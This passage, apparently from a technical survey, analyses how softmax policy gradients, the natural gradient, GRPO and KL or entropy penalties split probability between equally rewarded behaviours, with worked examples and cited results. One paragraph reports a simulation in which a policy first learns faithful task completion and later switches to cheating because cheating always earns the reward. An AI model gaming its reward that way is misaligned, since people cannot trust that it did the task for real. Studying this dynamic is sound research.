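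The sum of all the logits is fixed and those of the worse behaviours fall without bound, so the sum of the tied behaviours' logits must rise without bound. B's v is always at least c, so its logit can never exceed −log c. The logits of the other tied behaviours that started out less likely than A are bounded in the same way. A's logit must therefore rise without bound, which takes v_A to zero and the ratio 1 + c/v_A to infinity. In the limit A has all the probability.

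If A and B start exactly equal, c is zero and they stay equal. If several of the equally rewarded behaviours share the highest starting probability, they converge to equal probabilities and the rest converge to zero. Any difference in the starting probabilities eventually decides the outcome, but this can take a very long time. Suppose A starts at 0.4001, B at 0.3999 and C at 0.2. Then c is only 0.00125, and A becomes twice as likely as B when v_A has also fallen to 0.00125. By that point C's probability is below one in ten billion.

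With finite steps, the difference between v_A and v_B is only approximately constant, but the limit is the same. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021) prove in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* that exact softmax updates reach the best reward for any learning rates whose sum is infinite, such as a constant rate. The shortfall r* − J, summed over all steps, is also infinite. If the sum were finite, every logit would move only a finite distance, because the updates to the worse behaviours shrink along with the shortfall. All behaviours would then keep some probability, so the shortfall would not vanish and its sum would be infinite, which is a contradiction. Each step adds η(p_A − p_B) times the shortfall to the log-ratio, and p_A − p_B eventually stays above some positive number, so the log-ratio grows without limit.

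### The running example solved

The two conserved quantities determine the whole path of the three-behaviour example. If the starting logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, each v starts as the reciprocal of a probability: v_A = 2, v_B = 10/3 and v_C = 5. The difference v_B − v_A stays at 4/3. A fixed sum of logits means a fixed product of the v's, so v_A × v_B × v_C stays at 100/3. Once v_A is known, these two equations give v_B and v_C, and with them the policy:

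p_A / p_B = 1 + 4/(3v_A)

p_C / (1 − p_C) = 0.03 v_A²(v_A + 4/3)² / (2v_A + 4/3)

Integrating dv_A/dt = −p_C/Z gives the time at which the policy reaches each point. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so with η = 0.1, ten updates make one unit.

| Probability of C | Time | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.67 |
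| 10% | 4.4 | 0.593 | 0.307 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 63 | 0.782 | 0.208 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 570 | 0.904 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 5,300 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 28 |
| 0.0001% | 500,000 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 268 |

B's probability rises slightly at first because B gains some of the probability that C loses. It falls later, when C has little probability left and A's gains come mostly from B.

Most of B's decline happens after the reward has almost stopped improving. At time 63 the average reward is already 0.99, but the policy still chooses B about a fifth of the time. B doesn't fall to 1% until about time 69,000, roughly 1,100 times as long as C took. Someone who watched only the reward would have stopped training long before that. The theorem about the limit is therefore a poor guide to what a training run of ordinary length will produce. It is more useful to predict a moderate shift towards the likelier behaviour.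 When C is down to 1%, the ratio of A to B is 3.8, whereas under the replicator equation it would have stayed at 1.67.

### How fast the losing behaviour fades

C has the same role here as defectors had in the contest between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. The defectors died out quickly enough for the ratio to settle, but C declines so slowly that its total effect on the ratio grows without limit.

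To see how slowly, suppose that A already has nearly all the probability and that n behaviours earn less than r*. Let sₘ = pₘ(r* − rₘ) be the amount by which behaviour m lowers the average reward. The shortfall r* − J is the sum of these amounts. The logit of m falls at a rate of about sₘ, while A's logit rises at a rate of about the whole shortfall. Since pₘ depends on the difference between these two logits, log pₘ falls at about sₘ plus the shortfall. A behaviour with a larger sₘ fades faster, so all the sₘ approach a common value s, and the shortfall approaches ns. This gives

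ds/dt ≈ −(n + 1)s², and so s ≈ 1 / ((n + 1)t)

The probability of each worse behaviour therefore falls in proportion to 1/t. The log-ratio of A's probability to B's grows at about the rate of the shortfall, which is n/((n + 1)t). Integrating this rate gives about (n/(n + 1)) log t, so the ratio grows in proportion to t^(n/(n+1)), and B's probability falls in proportion to t^(−n/(n+1)).

With one worse behaviour, B's probability falls as one over the square root of t, so training a hundred times longer makes B only ten times rarer. The last two rows of the table show this pattern. As the number of worse behaviours grows, the exponent of t approaches −1, and B's probability falls almost as fast as theirs.

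The number of worse behaviours also matters early in training. Suppose nine failing behaviours share C's starting probability of 0.2 equally, while A and B start at 0.5 and 0.3 as before. When the total probability of failure has fallen to 1%, the ratio of A to B is about 17 instead of 3.8. At 0.01% it is about 1,060 instead of 28. Each failing behaviour now has a small probability, so the gradient hardly lowers its logit. Failures therefore become rarer mostly because the logits of A and B rise, and A's rises fastest. Geodesic studied only three actions and lists higher dimensions as a question for further work. This calculation suggests that amplification is much stronger when there are many ways to fail, at least if each has its own logit.

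At the other extreme, if every possible behaviour is rewarded equally, their probabilities don't change. For example, if a model always solves a mathematics problem, whichever method it uses, training on that problem doesn't change how often it uses each method. The amount of amplification therefore depends on how much the model still has to learn, as well as on the starting ratio.

### When the tie is not exact

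Amplification can temporarily outweigh a real difference in reward. Suppose that B earns 1 and A only 0.99, with the same starting probabilities as before. The replicator equation would favour B from the start, if only slightly. Under the softmax gradient, B gains on A only when p_B(r_B − J) is at least p_A(r_A − J). Mei and colleagues rearrange this condition into

r_B − r_A ≥ (1 − p_B / p_A)(r_B − J)

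At the start, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.205, or 0.082, so p_B/p_A falls even though B has the higher reward. This raises the factor 1 − p_B/p_A above 0.4, so B cannot begin to catch up with A until the average reward is within 0.025 of the maximum.

Mei and colleagues give a more extreme example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. They then swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05. The policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The variables of Barzdukas and colleagues help to explain the delay. The best action's v starts at 100 and the second-best's at 20. If the two rewards were equal, this gap of 80 would stay constant. Here the gap in v shrinks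 at a rate of 0.1/Z, where 0.1 is the difference in reward, and the second-best action stays likelier until the gap reaches zero.

Geodesic applies the same reasoning to an AI system that can either do a task faithfully, which works on 80% of tasks, or cheat, which always earns the reward. If cheating starts out rare enough, the simulated policy learns the faithful behaviour first. With enough further training it switches to cheating, because in this model the exact gradient always ends at the highest reward. A favourable start can therefore decide the outcome permanently only if the tie is exact. In a near tie it decides which behaviour dominates at first, though this phase may outlast training.

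### Convergence proofs with several optimal actions

The winner-take-all limit also complicates proofs that a policy gradient reaches the best reward at a given speed. In the bandit proof by Mei and colleagues, the gradient cannot vanish too early because its length is at least the probability of the best action times the shortfall in reward, and that probability stays above a positive floor throughout training. But if A and B are both best, B's probability goes to zero, so a proof that followed B would have no such floor.

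This is why Mei and colleagues switch to the total probability of the best actions. In their appendix, they prove the gradient inequality in this form, with an extra factor of one over the square root of the number of best actions, but they assume a unique best action for the remaining steps. In the bandit, those steps are easy to extend to several best actions. The total probability of the best actions is never zero and tends to 1, so it stays above a positive constant even though B's probability does not.

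Tasks with several states, in which one action affects which choices come next, are harder. Laroche and Tachet des Combes accepted the bandit proof but were not convinced that the result of Mei and colleagues holds for such tasks when there are several optimal policies. They objected that the key inequality sums over the actions that look best under the current policy, when it should sum over the truly optimal ones. The two sets can differ during training, because the value of an action depends on how well the policy acts afterwards.

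They describe how this could slow learning down. In some state, two actions are equally good under optimal play, but the policy has so far learned to follow up only one of them well. The other action's probability becomes very small. Later the policy improves in the states that the rare action leads to, and the rare action temporarily becomes the better one. Its logit hardly moves, because the update is proportional to its tiny probability. Laroche and Tachet des Combes had the same difficulty in their own proof of a convergence rate and had to assume that the optimal policy is unique. Their theorem that the policy eventually reaches the best reward does not need this assumption, but it gives no rate.

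In *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, Liu, Li and Wei (2024) allow for several optimal policies. In each state, they measure the probability that the policy gives to non-optimal actions. The shortfall in value lies between two fixed multiples of a weighted average of this probability over states. For exact softmax policy gradients with any constant step size, they report that the shortfall after k steps is at most a constant multiple of 1/k, provided that training can start in every state. The analysis tracks only the total probability of the optimal actions, so the rate does not show how the policy divides that probability among them.

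## Theory of tasks with many steps: ties that hold only for perfect execution

In a task with several decisions, the value of an early choice is its expected reward under the current policy, so it changes as the policy gets better at later decisions. Two early choices can therefore have equal values under a policy that never makes a mistake but unequal values earlier in training.

### Two routes to the same reward

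Suppose a policy first chooses between routes A and B. Route A then needs one more correct step, and route B needs five. An attempt earns 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. If each step succeeds with probability q, the expected reward is q for A and q⁵ for B. Both equal 1 when q is 1, but at q = 0.99 they are 0.99 and 0.95, and at q = 0.9 they are 0.9 and 0.59. When the error rate, 1 − q, is small, the gap is about four times the error rate.

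Let p be the probability of choosing A, and write V_A and V_B for the two values. The average reward is pV_A + (1 − p)V_B, so A's advantage is (1 − p)(V_A − V_B) and B's is −p(V_A − V_B). The exact gradient multiplies each advantage by the probability of the choice, which gives

d/dt log(p / (1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p)(V_A − V_B)

The ratio moves towards A as long as A is worth more, and stops moving when the values are equal.

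Assume for now that the steps improve equally fast on both routes, perhaps because other tasks train the same skills. Let the error rate start at 0.1 and halve every 10 units of time, with time measured as in the bandit example. If the policy starts out indifferent between the routes, the equation gives:

| Accuracy per step | Time | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
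| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 33 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 (limit) | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

Most of the shift happens early, while the policy still makes many mistakes. By the time the routes nearly tie, the policy takes A about six times as often as B, and the remaining difference in expected reward is too small to change this much. Faster learning leaves less time for a lead to build up. If the error rate halved every 5 units instead, the policy would end up taking A with probability 0.76. The natural policy gradient, which lacks the factor 2p(1 − p), would end up taking A about 160 times as often as B in the slower case. If the first choice also included an option that always fails, the ordinary gradient would go on to amplify A's lead, as it does in a bandit.

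### The route taken more often gets more practice

A policy can often learn the steps of a route only by taking it. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact gradient for a task with many states. Each logit's update is also proportional to how often the policy visits that logit's state, so the steps of a rarely chosen route improve slowly.

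To add this effect to the example, let each of the six steps have its own pair of logits, one for the correct action and one for a mistake. Each step starts with accuracy 0.9, and the policy trains all of them together with the first choice. If a is the error rate of A's step and b the error rate of each of B's steps, the exact gradient gives

da/dt = −2p a²(1 − a)²

db/dt = −2(1 − p) b²(1 − b)⁶

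The higher power for B arises because getting one of its steps right earns nothing unless the other four are also right.

From an even start, the policy chooses A with probability 0.87 by time 20 and 0.97 by time 100. A is then worth 0.99, but B is worth only 0.79 because the policy has had little training on B's steps. These values are still far from the near-tie of 0.99 and 0.95.

The probability of B, u = 1 − p, tends to zero. Once u and b are small and A almost always succeeds, u falls at a rate of about 10bu² and b at about 2ub². Dividing the first rate by the second gives du/db = 5u/b, so u is proportional to b⁵. The error rate b then falls in proportion to t^(−1/6), so t must grow by a factor of 64 to halve it. B's probability falls faster, in proportion to t^(−5/6).

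A large enough head start for B reverses the outcome, because extra practice can cancel A's advantage of being shorter. If A starts with a probability of only 0.05, B's steps get nearly all the practice. A's probability rises at first because A is still worth more, but it reaches only about 0.07 before B's value overtakes A's at around time 40. B then takes over.

Li and colleagues show that delays of this kind can compound when one decision depends on another. In their chain of states, the best action is worth almost 1, but only if the policy also acts well in the states that follow. A safer action gives a reward of about 0.5 immediately. Until the policy has learned what to do in the later states, the best action has a lower value than the safer one, so its probability falls. By the time its value is higher, its probability is too low to recover quickly. The learning time for each main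 state grows at least roughly as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places closer to the end. The total number of updates can therefore grow faster than exponentially with the length of the task, even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy.

The best action in that chain is strictly better, so the policy eventually returns to it. If the two actions tied under perfect execution, the harder one would never become more valuable than the safe one, so nothing would bring the policy back to it.

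### Training the last decision first

The long route is at a disadvantage because training adjusts the first choice while the later steps are still unreliable. *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) analyses a method that trains the last decision until it is nearly optimal, fixes it, and then does the same for each earlier decision, back to the first. While a decision is being trained, its options therefore have fixed values, as in a bandit. The method also starts each stage from a distribution that includes every state, so B's steps are trained however rarely the policy would choose B.

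Suppose this method trains every step in the two-route example to an accuracy of 0.999 before it trains the first choice. A then has an expected reward of 0.999 and B has 0.995. If the two routes start equally likely, A takes about 360 units of time to become twice as likely as B, compared with about 5 when the policy trains everything together. If every step were perfect, the expected rewards would be equal and training would not change the probabilities of the first choice.

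Klein and colleagues prove that, for a task with H decisions, the number of updates needed for a given accuracy grows at most as H³ with backward training and at most as H⁵ when all decisions are trained at once. They note that these are only upper bounds, but backward training also did better in a small example with five decisions. They also prove that with backward training from a uniform initial policy, the probability of the best action never falls below one divided by the number of actions. This rules out the long decline that causes the delay in Li and colleagues' chain.

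The method needs a way to start the learner partway through a task. The proofs also assume separate logits for every state, so that training an earlier decision does not change later ones. Klein and colleagues leave neural networks, where decisions share parameters, to future work.

### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example shows how a learner's own mistakes can determine its route. *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online textbook chapter, also uses this example. The learner crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1, while stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. The path along the cliff's edge takes 13 moves, and the path along the top row takes 17. Nine times in ten, the learner makes the move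 it currently rates highest. Otherwise, it picks one of the four directions at random.

Sutton and Barto compared two methods that estimate a value for each move in each square. Q-learning values a move as if the learner will make the best possible moves afterwards. SARSA uses the move that the learner actually makes next, which is sometimes random. Q-learning learned to walk along the edge, while SARSA learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. SARSA earned more reward during training, even though the edge path is optimal for a learner that makes no random moves.

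The risk of falling explains the result. At each step, the learner has a 2.5% chance of making a random move in any given direction. On the edge path, one direction leads over the cliff from the start and from each of the ten squares above the cliff, so the learner falls on about 24% of attempts. It loses an average of about 32 points to falls for each successful crossing, whereas the detour along the top row adds only 4 moves.

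Without random moves, the two paths earn −13 and −17, so they are not exactly tied. Neither method is a policy gradient, but a policy gradient, like SARSA, evaluates an action by what the current policy does afterwards. If the random moves gradually disappeared, both methods would converge to the edge path because it is four moves shorter. In an exact tie, there would be no such difference to move the policy back to the edge path.

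### Selection for mutational robustness

Evolution can separate types of equal fitness by how well they withstand mutation. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, model a network of genotypes that all reproduce at the same rate, surrounded by genotypes that reproduce far more slowly. A mutation changes one letter of the genetic sequence, which leaves some mutants on the network and others outside it.

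An RNA sequence of 18 letters has 54 possible single mutants, because each letter can change into three others. If d of these are on the network and a copy mutates with probability μ, the copy stays on the network with probability

1 − μ(1 − d/54)

With μ = 0.5, 72% of a sequence's offspring are viable if it has 24 viable mutants, and 55% if it has 5. The first sequence therefore leaves more viable offspring, although both produce copies equally fast. The number of viable mutants its offspring have also matters, so the population's final distribution depends on the whole network. Van Nimwegen and colleagues prove that in a large population, each genotype's share is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' shares.

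They tested the theory with simulated RNA on a network of 51,028 sequences that fold into the same shape. Sequences on this network have 12.0 neighbours on average, but the theory predicts an average of 15.7 across an evolved population. The simulated populations reached this figure whether they started from a sequence with 24 neighbours or one with 5. The effect requires the population size multiplied by the mutation rate to be well above 1. In smaller populations, nearly all members share one genotype, which moves over the network at random. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) extends the prediction to proteins.

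Robustness can even outweigh a difference in reproduction rate. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying computer programs, with a mutation rate four times higher in one population of each pair. In 12 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself much faster than its counterpart, but the slower program won when the two competed at a high enough mutation rate. This resembles cliff walking more than a tie, since one type is better without errors.

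### Where the parallel with exploration noise holds

Mistakes in carrying out a route are like mutations in that the policy gradient and natural selection both respond to average results, including the errors. If each step's accuracy stayed at 0.9, A would always have the higher value, and the policy would converge to it.

The mutation rate in these models is fixed, but a policy's mistakes usually become rarer as it learns. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows that when a policy adds Gaussian noise to a continuous action, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel, its gradient follows the value averaged over that noise. This favours a broad range of good actions over a narrow range with the same peak value. The preference disappears as the noise shrinks to zero. Entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for staying random, can preserve some of this noise.

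Mutations also change what an organism passes on, while a mistaken action leaves the policy's parameters unchanged until the next update. A mutation is more like a random change to the parameters. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares simulated humanoids trained to walk by an evolution strategy with equally successful walkers trained by TRPO, a policy-gradient method. The evolution strategy adds random noise of a fixed size to a network's parameters and maximises the average reward of the perturbed copies. The TRPO networks were significantly less robust to parameter noise.

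The evidence on robustness to parameter noise is mixed, though. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two policy-gradient methods looked more robust to it than the other methods tested, but there was no clear trend across games. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof that if small changes to the parameters leave the reward unchanged, the policy is also robust to small changes to its actions. A policy that has learned to avoid mistakes on one route is not necessarily robust to either kind of change.

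### Solution length in language models

The closest test of the two-route prediction comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*. They trained a small GPT-2 language model to solve sums with 24 additions in 5, 6, 8, 12 or 24 steps, with all five lengths equally common in the training data. Every length gives the right answer if the model makes no mistakes, so all five tie under perfect execution. The model's actual accuracies differed:

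| Steps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

Wu and colleagues then applied PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, rewarding only correct answers. Over 40 training steps, the model shifted towards the 5-step solutions. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the first four accuracies all imply about 99% accuracy per step. Most of the difference in accuracy between these lengths therefore comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, as in the two-route example.

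The shortest solution can be less reliable than a longer one, because each of its steps has to do more. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as solutions get longer. On hard competition problems, the best length was 14 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. Which solution best tolerates errors therefore depends on the model, and can change as the model improves.

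Three other papers fit this account. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often shortens answers without any penalty for length, especially early in training, when the theory predicts the largest gap. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) compared five reinforcement-learning algorithms and found that they converged to similar lengths, and that noisier training favoured shorter solutions. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the shortest of several answers to the same mathematics question raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over a random choice. Longer answers may be less accurate partly because a model that gets stuck tends to write more.

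Answers can also get shorter for a reason unrelated to mistakes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that when training divides an answer's advantage by its length, each token of a short correct answer is reinforced more than each token of a long one, even though both answers earn the same reward. This could explain some of the shortening that Wu and colleagues saw when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to remove the division by length and compare solutions of equal length that differ in how many mistakes they can tolerate.

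## Theory of other update rules, regularisation and shared parameters

The winner-take-all result holds for the plain softmax gradient when each behaviour has its own logit. If the update to each logit is not multiplied by the behaviour's probability, the ratio between the probabilities of tied behaviours stays fixed. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes only the speed. An entropy bonus or a penalty for leaving a reference model makes one particular split of probability between the tied behaviours optimal. If behaviours share parameters, the learner can converge to the one that starts out less likely.

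### The natural policy gradient

The plain gradient is the steepest direction when one measures a step by how far the logits move. The natural policy gradient instead measures how far the policy moves, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two policies p and q:

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the policies are equal and positive otherwise. If each logit changes by a small amount dᵢ, the divergence between the old and new policies is about ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)², where d̄ is the probability-weighted average of the changes. Changing the logit of a rare behaviour is therefore a small step as measured by the divergence.

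For the steepest direction under this measure, the derivative of the step's size must match the ordinary gradient for every behaviour:

pᵢ(dᵢ − d̄) = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The probabilities cancel, and dᵢ = rᵢ − J is a solution because advantages average to zero. Each logit now changes at a rate equal to its advantage, so each probability changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

This is the replicator equation. Two equally rewarded behaviours have equal advantages, so the log-ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. This also holds for finite steps, because an update adds the same amount, η(r* − J), to both logits at any learning rate η.

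Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same rule by assuming that each update chooses the new policy that maximises expected advantage minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the current policy. The solution multiplies each probability by exp(η × advantage) and rescales the results to sum to one. Equally rewarded behaviours get the same multiplier, and for small η the update follows the replicator equation.

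The argument extends to tasks with several decisions if the environment is deterministic, the reward comes at the end and every state has its own logits. The advantage of an action is then the value after it minus the value before it. Under the natural gradient, the log-probability of each action changes at a rate equal to its advantage. When these rates are summed over an attempt, the intermediate values cancel, so the log-probability of the whole attempt changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The ratio between the probabilities of two successful attempts therefore stays constant, even if one takes more steps.

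In the two-route example, route A needs one correct step and route B needs five, and each step has a starting accuracy of 0.9. The policy is initially equally likely to choose either route, so the probability of choosing A and completing it without error is 0.45, and for B it is 0.295. If the natural gradient trains every step, the policy ends up choosing A 60% of the time. With the plain gradient, which trains the less frequently chosen route less, the policy ends up always choosing A.

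### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, removed the action's probability as a factor in the softmax gradient for a different reason. They wanted learners to adapt when other players change their behaviour, and the plain softmax gradient is slow to make a rare action more likely again.

Hennes and colleagues' first example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They compared learners by regret, which is how much less total reward a learner earns than the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned. The softmax gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when the step size was tuned for each number of rounds. When they added a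 third action that always forfeits the round, its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The regret of Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in discrete steps, stayed nearly constant.

The difference arises when the opponent switches, because by then the learner hardly ever plays tails. The softmax gradient multiplies the advantage of tails by that tiny probability, while Hedge uses the whole advantage.

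Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) brings this behaviour to neural networks by changing one line of the algorithm. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and aₖ for the advantage of action k. The two updates are:

| Rule | Change in the parameters |
|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | η Σₖ aₖ × (gradient of pₖ with respect to θ) |
| NeuRD | η Σₖ aₖ × (gradient of zₖ with respect to θ) |

Differentiating a probability through the softmax introduces the factor pₖ. NeuRD skips this differentiation. If every action has its own logit, NeuRD is identical to the natural policy gradient and keeps the probability ratios between equally rewarded actions fixed. With a neural network, Hennes and colleagues show that NeuRD applies the natural gradient only to the softmax output and the ordinary gradient to the rest. This avoids inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter.

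The experiments compared the two rules on three small card games, two of them forms of poker, with 40 random initialisations each and rewards that changed sign twice during training. NeuRD converged faster and ended closer to equilibrium in all three. These tests measure how the rules adapt to changing rewards, and none involves a choice between tied actions. NeuRD also sums over all actions, so it needs an estimated value for each one. That is feasible in a card game but not in a language model, where each possible answer is an action.

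### Softmax gradients in games

One can also write the softmax gradient as a replicator equation with different payoffs. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Settings*, show that the two dynamics coincide if one replaces each action's payoff with a non-linear function of the whole policy. In a bandit, that function is pᵢ(rᵢ − J). At the start of the running example, it is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. Although A and B have equal rewards, their log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.04, the difference between these transformed payoffs.

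Bernasconi and colleagues prove that a softmax gradient learner facing a fixed opponent always converges to the best action, provided that action is unique. With more than two actions, however, the learner first moves towards an inferior action if it starts from certain policies. They characterise the region of such policies exactly and show that it never contains the uniform policy. The replicator equation has no such region. An opponent who could steer the learner into this region would slow its learning.

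The two dynamics agree more closely when the payoffs depend on how common each strategy is. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that in a single population playing against itself, both have the same stable mixtures, as long as every strategy has some share. In the hawk-dove game, for example, both dynamics restore the even split after a disturbance. No such force restores the mixture between tied bandit arms, so the extra factor of probability decides the outcome.

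With two separate learners, the softmax gradient cannot converge to an equilibrium in which both players mix all their actions. Bernasconi and colleagues show that, in suitable coordinates, a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a point. In their simulations, nearby starting points also moved far apart, which suggests chaos. The proof that a learner converges to the likelier of two equally rewarded behaviours therefore doesn't carry over to learners whose rewards depend on each other.

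### GRPO's average update

Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO by grouping a model's answers to one problem into methods, each with its own logit. Let c be the total probability of the wrong methods, and let yᵢ be the share of the correct probability that belongs to correct method i. For small steps and a perfect checker, the average update gives

dyᵢ/dt = (c(1 − c)/σ) × yᵢ(yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and the learning rate sets the unit of time. The sum Σⱼ yⱼ² is the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers use the same method. A method gains share if its own share exceeds this number and loses share otherwise.

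With shares of 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, the threshold is 0.53, so A gains share and B loses it. With three correct methods at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.345. The second method starts just above the threshold and gains share at first, but the threshold rises as the leading method grows, and the second method then declines.

Rad and colleagues prove that the correct method that is most likely at the start ends up with all the probability. Their paper appeared in January 2026, six months before Barzdukas and colleagues' proof of amplification.

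Unlike correct methods, wrong methods become more equally likely as their probabilities all shrink, because the most likely one's logit falls fastest. An unreliable checker multiplies both effects by the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A positive difference below 1 slows both effects, and a negative difference reverses them, so that correct methods even out while a single wrong method takes over.

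To test the effect of checker errors, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points with a perfect checker and by 0.6 points when the difference was zero, and fell by 12.6 points when the difference was −0.1. These results support the prediction about total accuracy. The researchers did not measure which correct method gained, so only the proof supports that part of the theory.

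### Dividing by the standard deviation

With a perfect checker, the formula of Rad and colleagues differs from the plain softmax gradient only in dividing by σ. All behaviours share the same σ at any moment, so dividing by it scales every logit's rate of change by the same factor. The policy therefore follows the same path, but at a different speed.

For rewards of 0 and 1, σ is √(c(1 − c)), which shrinks as failures become rare. The division therefore speeds up training most when there is least left to learn. Integrating along the path of the running example gives these times:

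| Probability of C | Ratio of A to B | Time without division | Time with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.93 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 63 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 570 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 28 | 5,300 | 110 |
| 0.0001% | 268 | 500,000 | 1,000 |

B falls to 1% at about time 380 instead of 69,000. A change of speed can therefore determine whether B is lost during training or only long after training would have stopped.

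The table overstates the effect in practice, because GRPO uses the standard deviation of each small group of answers, and a group with no failures produces no update. When failures are rare, the speed-up approaches √(K − 1) for groups of K answers. For groups of 16 this is about 3.9, whereas the formula with the true σ would give 100 when C is down to 0.01%. The average update still has exactly the same direction as the true gradient. Given the number of correct answers in a group, the methods they use are drawn at random in proportion to the shares yᵢ, and the same holds for the wrong answers. The average update therefore raises the correct logits in proportion to their shares and lowers the wrong ones in proportion to theirs, as the true gradient does.

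### Optima under an entropy bonus and a KL penalty

Regularisation changes the objective, so it can determine which of several equally rewarded behaviours the learner converges to. An entropy bonus adds τ times the policy's entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, to the expected reward. A KL penalty subtracts τ times KL(p, q), the policy's divergence from a fixed reference policy q, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient τ sets the strength of each term.

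To find the optimum under the KL penalty, consider moving a little probability from one behaviour to another. At the optimum this cannot raise the objective, so rᵢ − τ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) must be the same for every behaviour. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(rᵢ/τ)

log(p_A / p_B) = log(q_A / q_B) + (r_A − r_B)/τ

If A and B tie, the last term is zero and they keep the reference's ratio. An entropy bonus is the same as a penalty with a uniform reference, so it makes tied behaviours equally likely. With τ = 0.5 the running example has these optima:

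| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and entropy bonus | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| Reward and KL penalty, with the starting policy as reference | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 |

A weaker regulariser reduces C's share but leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged.

The formula also shows that a weak penalty roughly preserves the ratio of two methods' probabilities only if their success rates are equal or very nearly equal. If the methods succeed 91% and 90% of the time, the difference multiplies that ratio by only about 1.1 when τ = 0.1, but by about 22,000 when τ = 0.001.

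Training with a weak penalty can take a long time to reach these optima. When the reference is the starting policy, the penalty has no effect on the first step, so under the plain gradient the log-ratio of A to B still initially rises at a rate of 0.04. Once C's probability is close to zero, the penalty moves the ratio of A to B back towards its reference value of 5 to 3. Near that value, the remaining deviation halves every 1.5/τ units of time. With τ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, each halving takes about 15,000 updates.

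The KL optimum in the table is also the policy that the replicator equation reaches at time 2. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove this correspondence for tasks with many states. If the natural gradient starts from the reference policy and has no penalty, then at time 1/τ it reaches the policy that is optimal under a penalty of strength τ. Weakening the penalty and training longer without one therefore lead to the same limit, which is the optimal policy closest to the reference. In the running example, that policy gives A a probability of 0.625 and B a probability of 0.375.

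Müller and Cayci also show that the reward lost to the penalty shrinks exponentially in 1/τ. With τ = 0.1, the best regularised policy in the example fails about once in 90,000 attempts. An older general bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.022, or about one failure in 45.

### Actor-critic and high-entropy policies

*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves a theorem that appears to contradict the winner-take-all result. In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor adjusts the policy. The theorem shows that, even without an entropy bonus, a simple version of this method stays within a fixed distance of the policy that chooses evenly among the optimal actions in every state.

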